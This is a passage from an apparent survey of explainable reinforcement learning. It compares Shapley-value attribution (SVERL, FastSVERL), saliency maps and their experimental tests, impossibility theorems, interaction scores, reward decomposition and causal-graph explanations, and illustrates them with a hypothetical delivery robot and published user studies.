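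The larger contribution of Beechey and colleagues is to separate three things that a feature can influence. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), calculates one set of scores for each:

- Behaviour is the probability of the action.
- The outcome is the return that the agent actually gets, on average. To score a feature's influence on it, SVERL works out how the agent would act in this state without that information, and what this would cost.
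- The prediction is an estimate of that return. Here SVERL hides features only from whoever makes the estimate, while the agent still sees everything.

The delivery robot shows how far these can diverge. If it knew neither feature, it would take the long way a quarter of the time and earn 1.5 points on average on this trip. With one feature known it would earn 2, and with both it earns 3. An observer who wanted to predict the return would start from 5.125, the average over all four situations. The estimate would fall to 4.25 on hearing about the stairs or to 4.5 on hearing about the load, and to 3 on hearing about both. The Shapley values are:

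| Influence on | Stairs | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (chance of the long way) | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Outcome (points) | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Prediction (points) | −1.19 | −0.94 |

Stairs are a problem for a loaded robot, so they lower the prediction. But the robot earns more reward because it detects them. A user who mistook the last row for the middle one would conclude that the robot would do better without its stair sensor.

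Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with tic-tac-toe. The agent plays X against a perfect opponent, gets −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and cannot win. In their example, the opponent has two squares in a line, and the agent must block the third or lose. The scores for the outcome are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. The scores for the prediction are zero for every square. The agent plays perfectly, so every state leads to a draw, the expected return is always 0, and no square helps to predict it.

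Earlier researchers often applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, directly to an agent's value estimates (Q-values) and presented the results as an explanation of the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and colleagues showed that this explains only the prediction. They used a small grid on which the best move is always north. In one square, the Shapley values for the Q-values give the agent's north-south position a score of −0.5, because that position indicates how far away the goal is. Yet the agent would go north and earn the same return without knowing its position.

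### What do Shapley values cost to compute?

The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, and SVERL has to average over the states for each combination. Beechey and colleagues did the exact calculation for a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, but they still had to estimate the returns by simulation. A chessboard, with each of its 64 squares as a feature, has more than 18 billion billion combinations.

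Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the values instead. One network learns what the policy does on average when some features are missing, and a second learns to produce the Shapley values. Explaining the outcome requires another network to estimate returns. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network. They tested this method, FastSVERL, on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The typical error was therefore less than 0.1 per value, which is good enough to find the main features but perhaps not to rank two features with similar values.

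In versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, explaining behaviour took 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second. The number of updates hardly grew with the size of the game. But nobody can calculate the exact values for games this large, so the accuracy is unknown. Beechey and Şimşek did not record how long the computations took and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

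A game screen has thousands of pixels, so Shapley methods for such games usually need a shorter description of it first. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress each screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers and then scores those. The learned numbers may not correspond to anything a player would recognise, so a user may not be able to interpret a high score for one of them as they could a high score for "load". One of the paper's Ms. Pacman agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, and all its scores were close to zero. This follows from the efficiency axiom, because an action that never varies leaves no difference to divide among the features.

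### The case for attribution

Attribution is often the only kind of explanation available for a finished policy. Perturbation methods require only the ability to change the input and read the output, so they work on any trained policy without retraining it. SARFA also works on the chess engine Stockfish. The version that Puri and colleagues used was a search program with a hand-written formula for judging positions, not a learned policy.

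A saliency map can also show that a policy relies on something it shouldn't. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each game screen, which encoded the move a strong agent would most probably make, and trained new agents on these screens. An agent that uses the hints can play well without learning anything about the game, but it will fail as soon as the hints are removed. Its saliency map highlights the top edge of the screen, and Greydanus and colleagues report that the maps helped people without expertise detect such agents. To spot this fault, a user doesn't need to know how the policy combines its inputs, since the hint pixels shouldn't influence it at all. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) criticizes how researchers use saliency maps, but accepts them as a tool for exploration.

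The best evidence that attribution can help people with a task comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
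| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, and were about 10 seconds faster. The other two kinds of map made them much less accurate. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from Greydanus's method often confused people by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the tactic. They also write that the maps from Iyer's method were marginally better than none, but in their own figures, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with those maps as with no map. A user is apparently better off with no map than with a poor one, and may be unable to tell which kind they have.

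The study measured how well players solved puzzles, not how well they understood the agent. Stockfish's move was presumably the solution to the puzzle, so a good map worked as a hint about where to look. Nobody asked the players what Stockfish would do in a different position, or why it preferred its move to another. The maps also did not show the tactic connecting the few highlighted pieces, but the players knew enough chess to find it themselves.

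## Is it enough to know which inputs matter?

Users who know a task less well than those players knew chess have little besides the scores to help them understand a policy, but policies that behave in opposite ways can produce identical scores.

### Two robots with the same scores

Two hypothetical robots face the same four situations as the delivery robot, all equally common. Neither has a sensible policy, but they keep the arithmetic short. The matching robot takes the long way when stairs and load are both present or both absent. The graded robot always takes it when both are present, half the time when only one is, and never when neither is.

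| Situation | Matching robot: chance of the long way | Graded robot: chance of the long way |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, loaded | 1 | 1 |
| Stairs, unloaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| No stairs, loaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| No stairs, unloaded | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that each robot has just met stairs with a load and taken the long way. Someone who knew neither feature would put the chance of this at 0.5 for both robots, because each column averages 0.5. Learning that there are stairs leaves the chance at 0.5 for the matching robot, since the first two rows of its column average (1 + 0)/2. For the graded robot it raises the chance to (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Learning about the load alone has the same effect as learning about the stairs alone, and knowing both features raises the chance to 1 for either robot. The Shapley values follow:

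| Order | Matching: stairs add | Matching: load adds | Graded: stairs add | Graded: load adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Load first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both robots therefore have the same explanation. A colleague waiting for an empty robot on a floor without stairs has to choose a door. The matching robot will certainly come the long way and the graded robot certainly won't, but the colleague can't tell from the scores which kind is coming.

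Many other policies have the same scores. For any number q from 0 to 1, a robot could always take the long way when both features are present, take it (1 − q)/2 of the time when only one is, and take it q of the time when neither is. Its scores at the stairs with a load would be 0.25 and 0.25 whatever the value of q. The scores are therefore consistent with every possible answer to the colleague's question, from never to always.

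Explanations from other situations would help only a little. On a floor without stairs and with no load, the scores for taking the long way are 0.25 each for the matching robot and −0.25 each for the graded one. But by the time the user sees these scores, they have watched the robot in that situation and know what it does there.

Methods that remove one feature at a time can distinguish these two robots, because removing the load lowers the chance of taking the long way to 0 for one and to 0.5 for the other. But they can't distinguish the matching robot from the original delivery robot, since both switch to the short route if either the load or the stairs are removed. The difference appears only when both are removed, because the matching robot then goes back to the long way.

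### What happened when researchers tested the maps

Researchers have often inferred rules from saliency maps anyway. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted area to be the agent's focus, and in 87% they also inferred features of the learned policy, such as what the agent had learned to recognise or aim at. Only three claims (7%) had further experimental support, and for one of those the support was saliency maps from more games. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

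Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own. The first came from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Breakout agents are famously said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball up it. In one frame, their agent's saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which seems to support this claim. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the map should be just as bright around a tunnel elsewhere in the wall.

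The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks did not produce a mirrored map, nor did mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. The tunnel's brightness on the map apparently depended on its position. The experiment measured the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so it removes a piece of evidence that the agent aims for the tunnel but doesn't prove that it never does.

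The other two hypotheses came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number just as often.
- They froze it for the whole game.
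- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. Yet the salience of the score display over time was nearly the same as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was between 0.04 and 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so it didn't show how the agent used the score.

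The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues got this impression from watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and salience for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions themselves, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, so there was hardly any sign of the pattern they thought they had seen.

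These experiments changed the state of the game, whereas a saliency method changes only the image the network receives. A game program keeps a record of the score and the position of every object, and draws each frame from that record. Blurring part of a frame leaves the record unchanged and produces an image the program would never draw. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its response to them may mean little. Moving an enemy in the record produces a proper frame, and the game continues from there, so the experimenter can see what the agent does next and how its score suffers. For the delivery robot, a saliency method would smudge the stairs in its camera image, while an experiment of this kind would send it to a floor without stairs.

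Later work on Pong showed that a sensible-looking map can lead people to the wrong rule. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well but had learned to rely on the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball and so is a good guide to its height. When the opponent was made invisible, an agent that had played well could no longer catch the ball. The agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone who knows Pong would assume that the agents watched the ball and moved to meet it.

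Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in other games by building more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. In one variation of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it, and average scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents mostly did worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues argue that changing the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. That may be too strong for policies with readable rules, but it seems right for a network explained with a heat map.

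### The impossibility theorems

The robots above are invented and the games are particular cases, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result. It concerns how a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same, which is a simpler question than what the combination rule is.

The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output over a set of reference inputs as the starting point. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along the path from a reference input to the actual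 one.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the reference inputs must lie further away. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the present input and almost any other way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are that flexible.

A robot with a single input shows why such scores can fail. Suppose the input is the weight of its load, all weights from 0 to 20 kg are equally common, and today's load is 10 kg. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal today's chance of the robot taking the long way minus the average chance. In one robot, that chance rises steadily from 0 with no load to 1 at 20 kg. In a second, it falls steadily from 1 to 0, and in a third it is 0.5 at every weight. All three have a chance of 0.5 today and an average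 of 0.5, so the weight scores zero each time. A user who took zero to mean "ignores the weight" would be right only about the third robot.

Changing a model's outputs far from 10 kg shifts their average, and therefore the score, without changing the model's behaviour near 10 kg. The proof extends this idea to show that when outputs can take any value, as Q-values can, any behaviour near the present input is compatible with any score. If a user relies on the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature, then in the worst case the share of rising models they identify correctly and the share of falling models they identify correctly add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

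Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because a worst case may not be typical. In a family of very simple curves, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets, including credit applications, wines and photographs. They used the scores to judge which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

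The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, and gradients do answer the question correctly for very small changes. It also doesn't apply to SARFA and the blurring methods, because they aren't both complete and linear. It doesn't cover a robot with two yes-or-no inputs, so the matching and graded robots needed a separate calculation. None of the networks in the experiments was a reinforcement learning policy, but the argument is about functions, and a policy network is a function. SVERL's scores for behaviour are complete, and they are also linear if the features vary independently.

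In their warning about SVERL, Beechey and colleagues add that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms", though people tend to infer causes from them anyway. In one Minesweeper position, for example, some unopened squares with mines under them had negative scores for the outcome, and a reader might conclude that seeing those squares makes the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues call this a reasonable hypothesis that needs checking, so they calculated how much each square contributed to the chance of the agent opening that same square. The contributions were positive, as the hypothesis predicted. They also admit to misreading their own numbers in an earlier paper on a taxi game, where they had considered only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value, so an end user reading a bar chart could surely make the same mistake.

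### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues view saliency maps as a tool for exploration. If they are right, a bright patch on a map is a reason to run an experiment, and the experiment provides the explanation.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency within each object on the screen, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 frames to get each object's share. In Breakout, the bricks' share was about 60% for agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. This suggests that changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When they recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents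 played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing. Agents still gave this ball some of their attention, and in trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it most often went for the one it gave more attention. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

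So a hypothesis from a saliency map can hold up when tested properly. The hypotheses that held up here were about which objects the agent depends on, while Atrey and colleagues' tunnel hypothesis was about what the agent does with the bricks. The recolouring shows that DQN agents need the bricks to look as they did in training, but it doesn't show what the agents use the bricks for. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of objects can hide relations between them, such as distance or speed, and a policy's rule may well depend on those relations.

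Testing also takes tools that end users rarely have. Atrey and colleagues needed a rebuilt version of each game so they could edit its contents. A passenger can't rearrange the traffic to see how a self-driving car responds, so someone else has to run the experiments and report the results.

### Removing objects, and removing them together

Another reply is that the older methods change the wrong things. Erasing a whole ghost or removing a chess piece is closer to a real change in the game than blurring a patch of pixels, and the result is easier to talk about. But this doesn't solve the problem, since Atrey and colleagues also tested object saliency, and their Amidar results above come from it.

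Removing several objects together is more useful. If someone takes away both the stairs and the load and runs the network again, the matching robot takes the long way and the graded robot doesn't, which is what the waiting colleague needed to know. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding what you want to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a question about ten features, about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A query also shows only the next action, so finding out where that action leads still requires a simulator.

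### Scores for interactions

Attribution methods can also score pairs of features. The simplest pair score for stairs and load is

I = v(both) − v(stairs) − v(load) + v(neither known)

where v is the chance of the long way for someone who knows only the features in brackets. For the matching robot, I = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For the graded robot, I = 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0. The pair score therefore separates two policies that ordinary Shapley values cannot. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that scores for single features cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate one another.

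In this small case the extra number even recovers the whole rule. One version of these scores, the Shapley-Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, keeps what each feature adds on its own separate from what the pair adds. At the stairs with a load, the matching robot gets 0 for stairs, 0 for load and 0.5 for the pair, and the graded robot gets 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Since each feature is present half the time, learning that it is absent moves the chance by the same amount in the opposite direction. With both absent, the pair's contribution changes sign twice and so stays the same:

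- Matching robot: 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 1
- Graded robot: 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0

These answers are right, but few users would do this sum, and the four-row table of what the robot does is easier to read.

As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out, a full account of d features has 2ᵈ parts, so researchers usually stop at small groups. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and the 64 squares of a chessboard have 2,016 pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) compares several ways of estimating interaction scores, some of which reduce computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter. If a policy's rule depends on three or four features at once, pair scores will only approximate it.

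A pair score can also be ambiguous. The overcautious robot, which takes the long way if there are stairs or a load, has a score of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either feature is enough by itself. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a negative score can also arise when one feature switches off another's effect, and the score doesn't show which has happened.

Nobody seems to have tested interaction scores on reinforcement learning policies yet, with or without users. ReShap, a method for Atari games that Qian and colleagues published in November 2026, still assigns credit to features individually.

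### Users who already know the rule

The last reply is that users can often supply the rule themselves, as the chess players did. A porter who hears "stairs and load" will think of falls and guess that the robot avoids stairs when it is loaded. That is correct for the delivery robot, but the porter would make the same guess about the matching robot and be wrong whenever it had no load on a floor without stairs. People supply a rule that makes sense to them, so this works only if the policy makes sense in the same way. In Pong, people who knew how to play were the most likely to misread the map.

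## Can a policy's choice be explained by the rewards and consequences it expects?

People who are told only that the robot responded to the stairs and the load have to guess what the long route is for. Several methods are meant to explain this through the rewards and consequences that made the route preferable. Such methods are fairly rare, and Saulières counts only 16 works that explain an action by the states the agent expects to reach and 10 that explain it by the rewards it expects.

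Some methods take the expected rewards and consequences from the agent's own estimates, while others take them from a simulation or a model of how the world works. These sources should agree when a well-trained agent is in a familiar environment. When they disagree, the agent's own estimates better explain why it chose that action.

### A separate Q-value for each type of reward

Reward decomposition starts before training. The designers name the types of reward, such as reaching the goal, taking steps and falling, and the agent receives a separate number for each type at every step. It then learns a separate Q-value for each type, usually with one neural network that has an output layer per type. To compare actions, it adds these values up:

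Q(s, a) = Σ Qᶜ(s, a)

Here c runs over the reward types. The agent takes the action with the highest total, just as it would with a single Q-value. Researchers originally split rewards like this to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, studied the parts as explanations. For the loaded delivery robot at the stairs, the parts are:

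| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Steps | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Falls | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | +2 |

The last column, called a reward difference explanation, shows why the agent chose the long route over the short one. The column would be very long for an agent with dozens of reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also introduced the minimum sufficient explanation, which keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the 5 points saved on falls outweigh the 3 lost on steps, so the whole explanation is "fewer falls".

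*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one reward type for the gopher and one for the ground. The agent chose to move left rather than move left and fire. Its choice had a higher expected gopher reward, by 0.396, and a lower expected ground reward, by 0.047, so the gopher reward explains the choice.

The agent chooses by adding up these numbers and comparing the totals, so the chart always correctly shows which type of reward decided the choice. But it doesn't show how the network computed −5 from a camera image.

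The chart also contains information that the designers' list of rewards lacks. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman for 1 point per normal pill, 5 per power pill and 20 to 160 per ghost eaten. An agent trained on these rewards concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, and its Q-values reflect this. Someone who read only the list of rewards would expect the agent to chase ghosts.

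Septon and colleagues also tested whether people can read the charts. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, called Fast and Furious, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. After exclusions, 127 people recruited online saw eight scenes for each agent, either as short videos or as still pictures with reward bars. Some groups saw the scenes in which the choice of action mattered most, and the others saw scenes picked at random. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

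The groups with reward bars did significantly better. The differences were large for Fast and Furious, whose two main rewards were close in size:

| Scenes | Video only | Pictures with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% correct | 44% correct |
| Most important | 26% correct | 55% correct |

People who only watched this agent drive did worse than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time with three possible answers. In a second study, with 159 people and the Ms. Pacman agents, participants who saw the bars also did better. Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Participants had to name the agent's priorities among rewards, which the bars display, and did not have to predict its actions. The highway participants who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than the others.

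### Which future does the agent expect?

The −5 for falls in the robot's chart is still an average, so it could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 points or a certain loss of 5. Someone who thinks 50 points is too small a penalty could not find that number in the chart, and someone who wants to lay non-slip mats could not tell how far they would have to reduce the risk. Milani and colleagues similarly write in their survey that explanations based on rewards may help lay people see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but that people need further explanation before they can act on these explanations.

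Yau and colleagues, who proved that nobody can in general recover an agent's expected future from its finished Q-values, record that future during training. Their agent learns a belief map, H(s, a), alongside its Q-values. The map contains the number of times the agent expects to take each action in each state later on, with later visits discounted. After every step, the training program updates it:

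H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the update, 1(s, a) adds one visit for the step just taken, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The rule has the same form as the one for updating Q-values, with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying the expected visits to each state-action pair by its reward and summing therefore gives exactly the agent's Q-value. For the short route, the delivery robot's map would contain 0.1 falls, which contribute 0.1 × −50 = −5 to the Q-value, so the user can see both the risk of a fall and its penalty.

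The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and start those values at zero. It doesn't cover neural networks, although Yau and colleagues report that the method worked well with them. They tried it on blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and a small taxi game. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown that it works in complex environments, where people need explanations most.

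Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by time. For each action, their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything after that. Training relies on the fact that a reward three steps away should be two steps away after the next step, so each number can learn from its neighbour in the following state. If the stairs come at the second step of the short route, the delivery robot's predictions are:

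- Short route: −1, −6, −1, +9
- Long route: −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +9

The lists add up to 1 and 3, as before. A user can see that something bad may happen at the second step of the short route, but would also need the reward types to know that it is a fall. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in future work.

They applied their method to three Atari agents that others had already trained. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals. In one scene from Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often it can shoot. In a scene from Seaquest, the agent expected the same rewards whether it fired or did nothing, except that one would come slightly later if it did nothing. Telling a user that the choice hardly mattered can be a good answer to why the agent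 didn't fire, but two nearly equal Q-values would not explain why it hardly mattered.

These predictions describe the retrained agent, not the original, which may have played similarly but expected something else. This doesn't matter if the retrained agent replaces the original. Towers and colleagues present the charts mainly as an aid for researchers and developers, and have not tested them on users.

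### What would have happened on the other route?

Users who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let them propose a whole course of action. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and the user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method has four steps:

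1. It turns the question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user asked about. The bonus fades with distance, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. To send the loaded delivery robot past the stairs, the bonus would have to exceed 2 points.
2. It simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps.
3. It translates the simulated states into terms that people understand, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", using classifiers trained for each term.
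4. It lists the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the simulation follow the most probable transition at each step, which produces a single path. On that path, the loaded robot always gets past the stairs, because it falls only one time in ten. The explanation would mention no fall and would show the short route reaching the goal three steps sooner, so the detour would look like a mistake. They also mention a Markov chain, which would keep track of the less likely outcomes and is therefore needed to explain a policy that avoids rare disasters.

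In a pilot study, 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid, chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and then said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of single actions, and preferred a lot of information to a little. The study measured these preferences but did not test what participants had understood. Van der Waa and colleagues add that participants may have found explanations of single actions trivial because the best action was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

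Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also compare the agent's path with the one the user expected, but describe the difference in terms of rewards. They train an additional network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns by a modified form of the Bellman equation, the usual rule for learning Q-values:

Uᶜ(sₜ, aₜ) = |rᶜₜ₊₁| + γ max Uᶜ(sₜ₊₁, a′)

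The reward rᶜ comes from source c alone, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so a penalty of 50 counts as 50. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but don't affect its actions, so they cannot make it perform worse.

For the loaded delivery robot, the step past the stairs has a fall influence of 5, which is 10% of 50. With a discount rate of 0.9, the step before it has an influence of 4.5 and the one before that 4.05, if we ignore the chance of passing the stairs more than once. The influence grows as the robot approaches the stairs. Because of the maximum, each predictor follows whichever actions lead to its source of reward, including actions the agent would never take. A high fall influence means that danger is close, not that the agent expects to fall.

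When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the program simulates two paths. One follows the policy, and the other starts with the action the user suggested and then follows the policy. The program averages each predictor along both paths and puts any clear differences into a sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". The word "fear" comes from the sentence template, and the number behind it is an average influence.

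Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these sentences on 81 people in four groups. Participants had to predict whether a red triangle would go up or down to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes in its way were dangerous. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after each person had guessed, so that every guess was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions with the same shape dangerous.

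| Explanation | Second round | Third round | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 90% | 95% | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average Q-value of each path | 81% | 81% | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Heat map of values | 79% | 79% | 63% (12 of 19) |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% (11 of 20) |

Experiential Explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two kinds. Their lead over Q-values was four people. They were also the only explanations that named the dangerous shape. Anyone who had read that the blue obstacles were dangerous knew most of what the next two rounds required, so a plain list of penalties might have worked just as well. One participant still wanted to know "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares?"

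The predictors are separate from the policy, so they can disagree with it. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the total predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. They argue that the predictors learn influences rather than actions, and that agreement is highest where decisions matter most. In the larger game Crafter, the combined influences differed from the agent's value estimates by only about 3% over nine test runs, but matching value estimates is easier than matching the agent's choices between similar actions.

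### Answers from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) connects actions to goals through a graph of causes and effects. The agent plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions. The researchers draw the graph by hand. In the graph, building supply depots increases the number of depots, training with enough depots and barracks increases the number of soldiers, and attacking with soldiers destroys enemy units and buildings. During training, the program learns an equation for each link that estimates how much one quantity changes another.

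To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports only the first and last links, because a complete chain could overwhelm the user. To answer "why not build barracks?", it works out when barracks would have been the right choice and compares those conditions with the current ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and the best number is three, so the answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

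In one study, four groups of 30 people watched the agent play and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
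| The quantity each action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The explanations in the first and third rows both mention an effect of the action, but the causal graph adds the goal that the effect serves and a contrast with the alternative. People who saw the causal graph made about one more correct prediction in eight, a significant difference. The more detailed graph was not significantly better than either baseline. None of the explanations significantly affected trust, and Madumal and colleagues remark that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

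*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, points out that the equations model the game and not the policy. The graph therefore shows why an action would be a good idea, which may differ from why the agent chose it. A graph linking stairs and loads to falls would justify the delivery robot's detour equally well if a faulty sensor had caused it.

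Their remedy combines the graph with a decision tree that imitates the policy, so that the answer mentions only causes that also appear in the tree. They also add the later action that the present one makes possible, for example "train marines" in order to "attack". They got this idea from 240 explanations that 30 people had written about the agent, which often referred to what it would do next. In a further study, 90 people each saw three scenarios with a different kind of explanation for each:

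| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph | Graph, tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% correct | About 50% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal graph only in the third, where participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent. An explanation that names the agent's later action is especially useful for that task because a teammate can prepare for the action.

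*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) replaces the hand-drawn graph with one learned from recorded games. Experts first choose the quantities that matter, such as the number of each type of unit in the strategy game MicroRTS. For each pair of quantities, a statistical model then makes many estimates of how much a change in one affects the other when the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow between the two if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. It produces a global graph for the agent's games as a whole and a local one for a single position.

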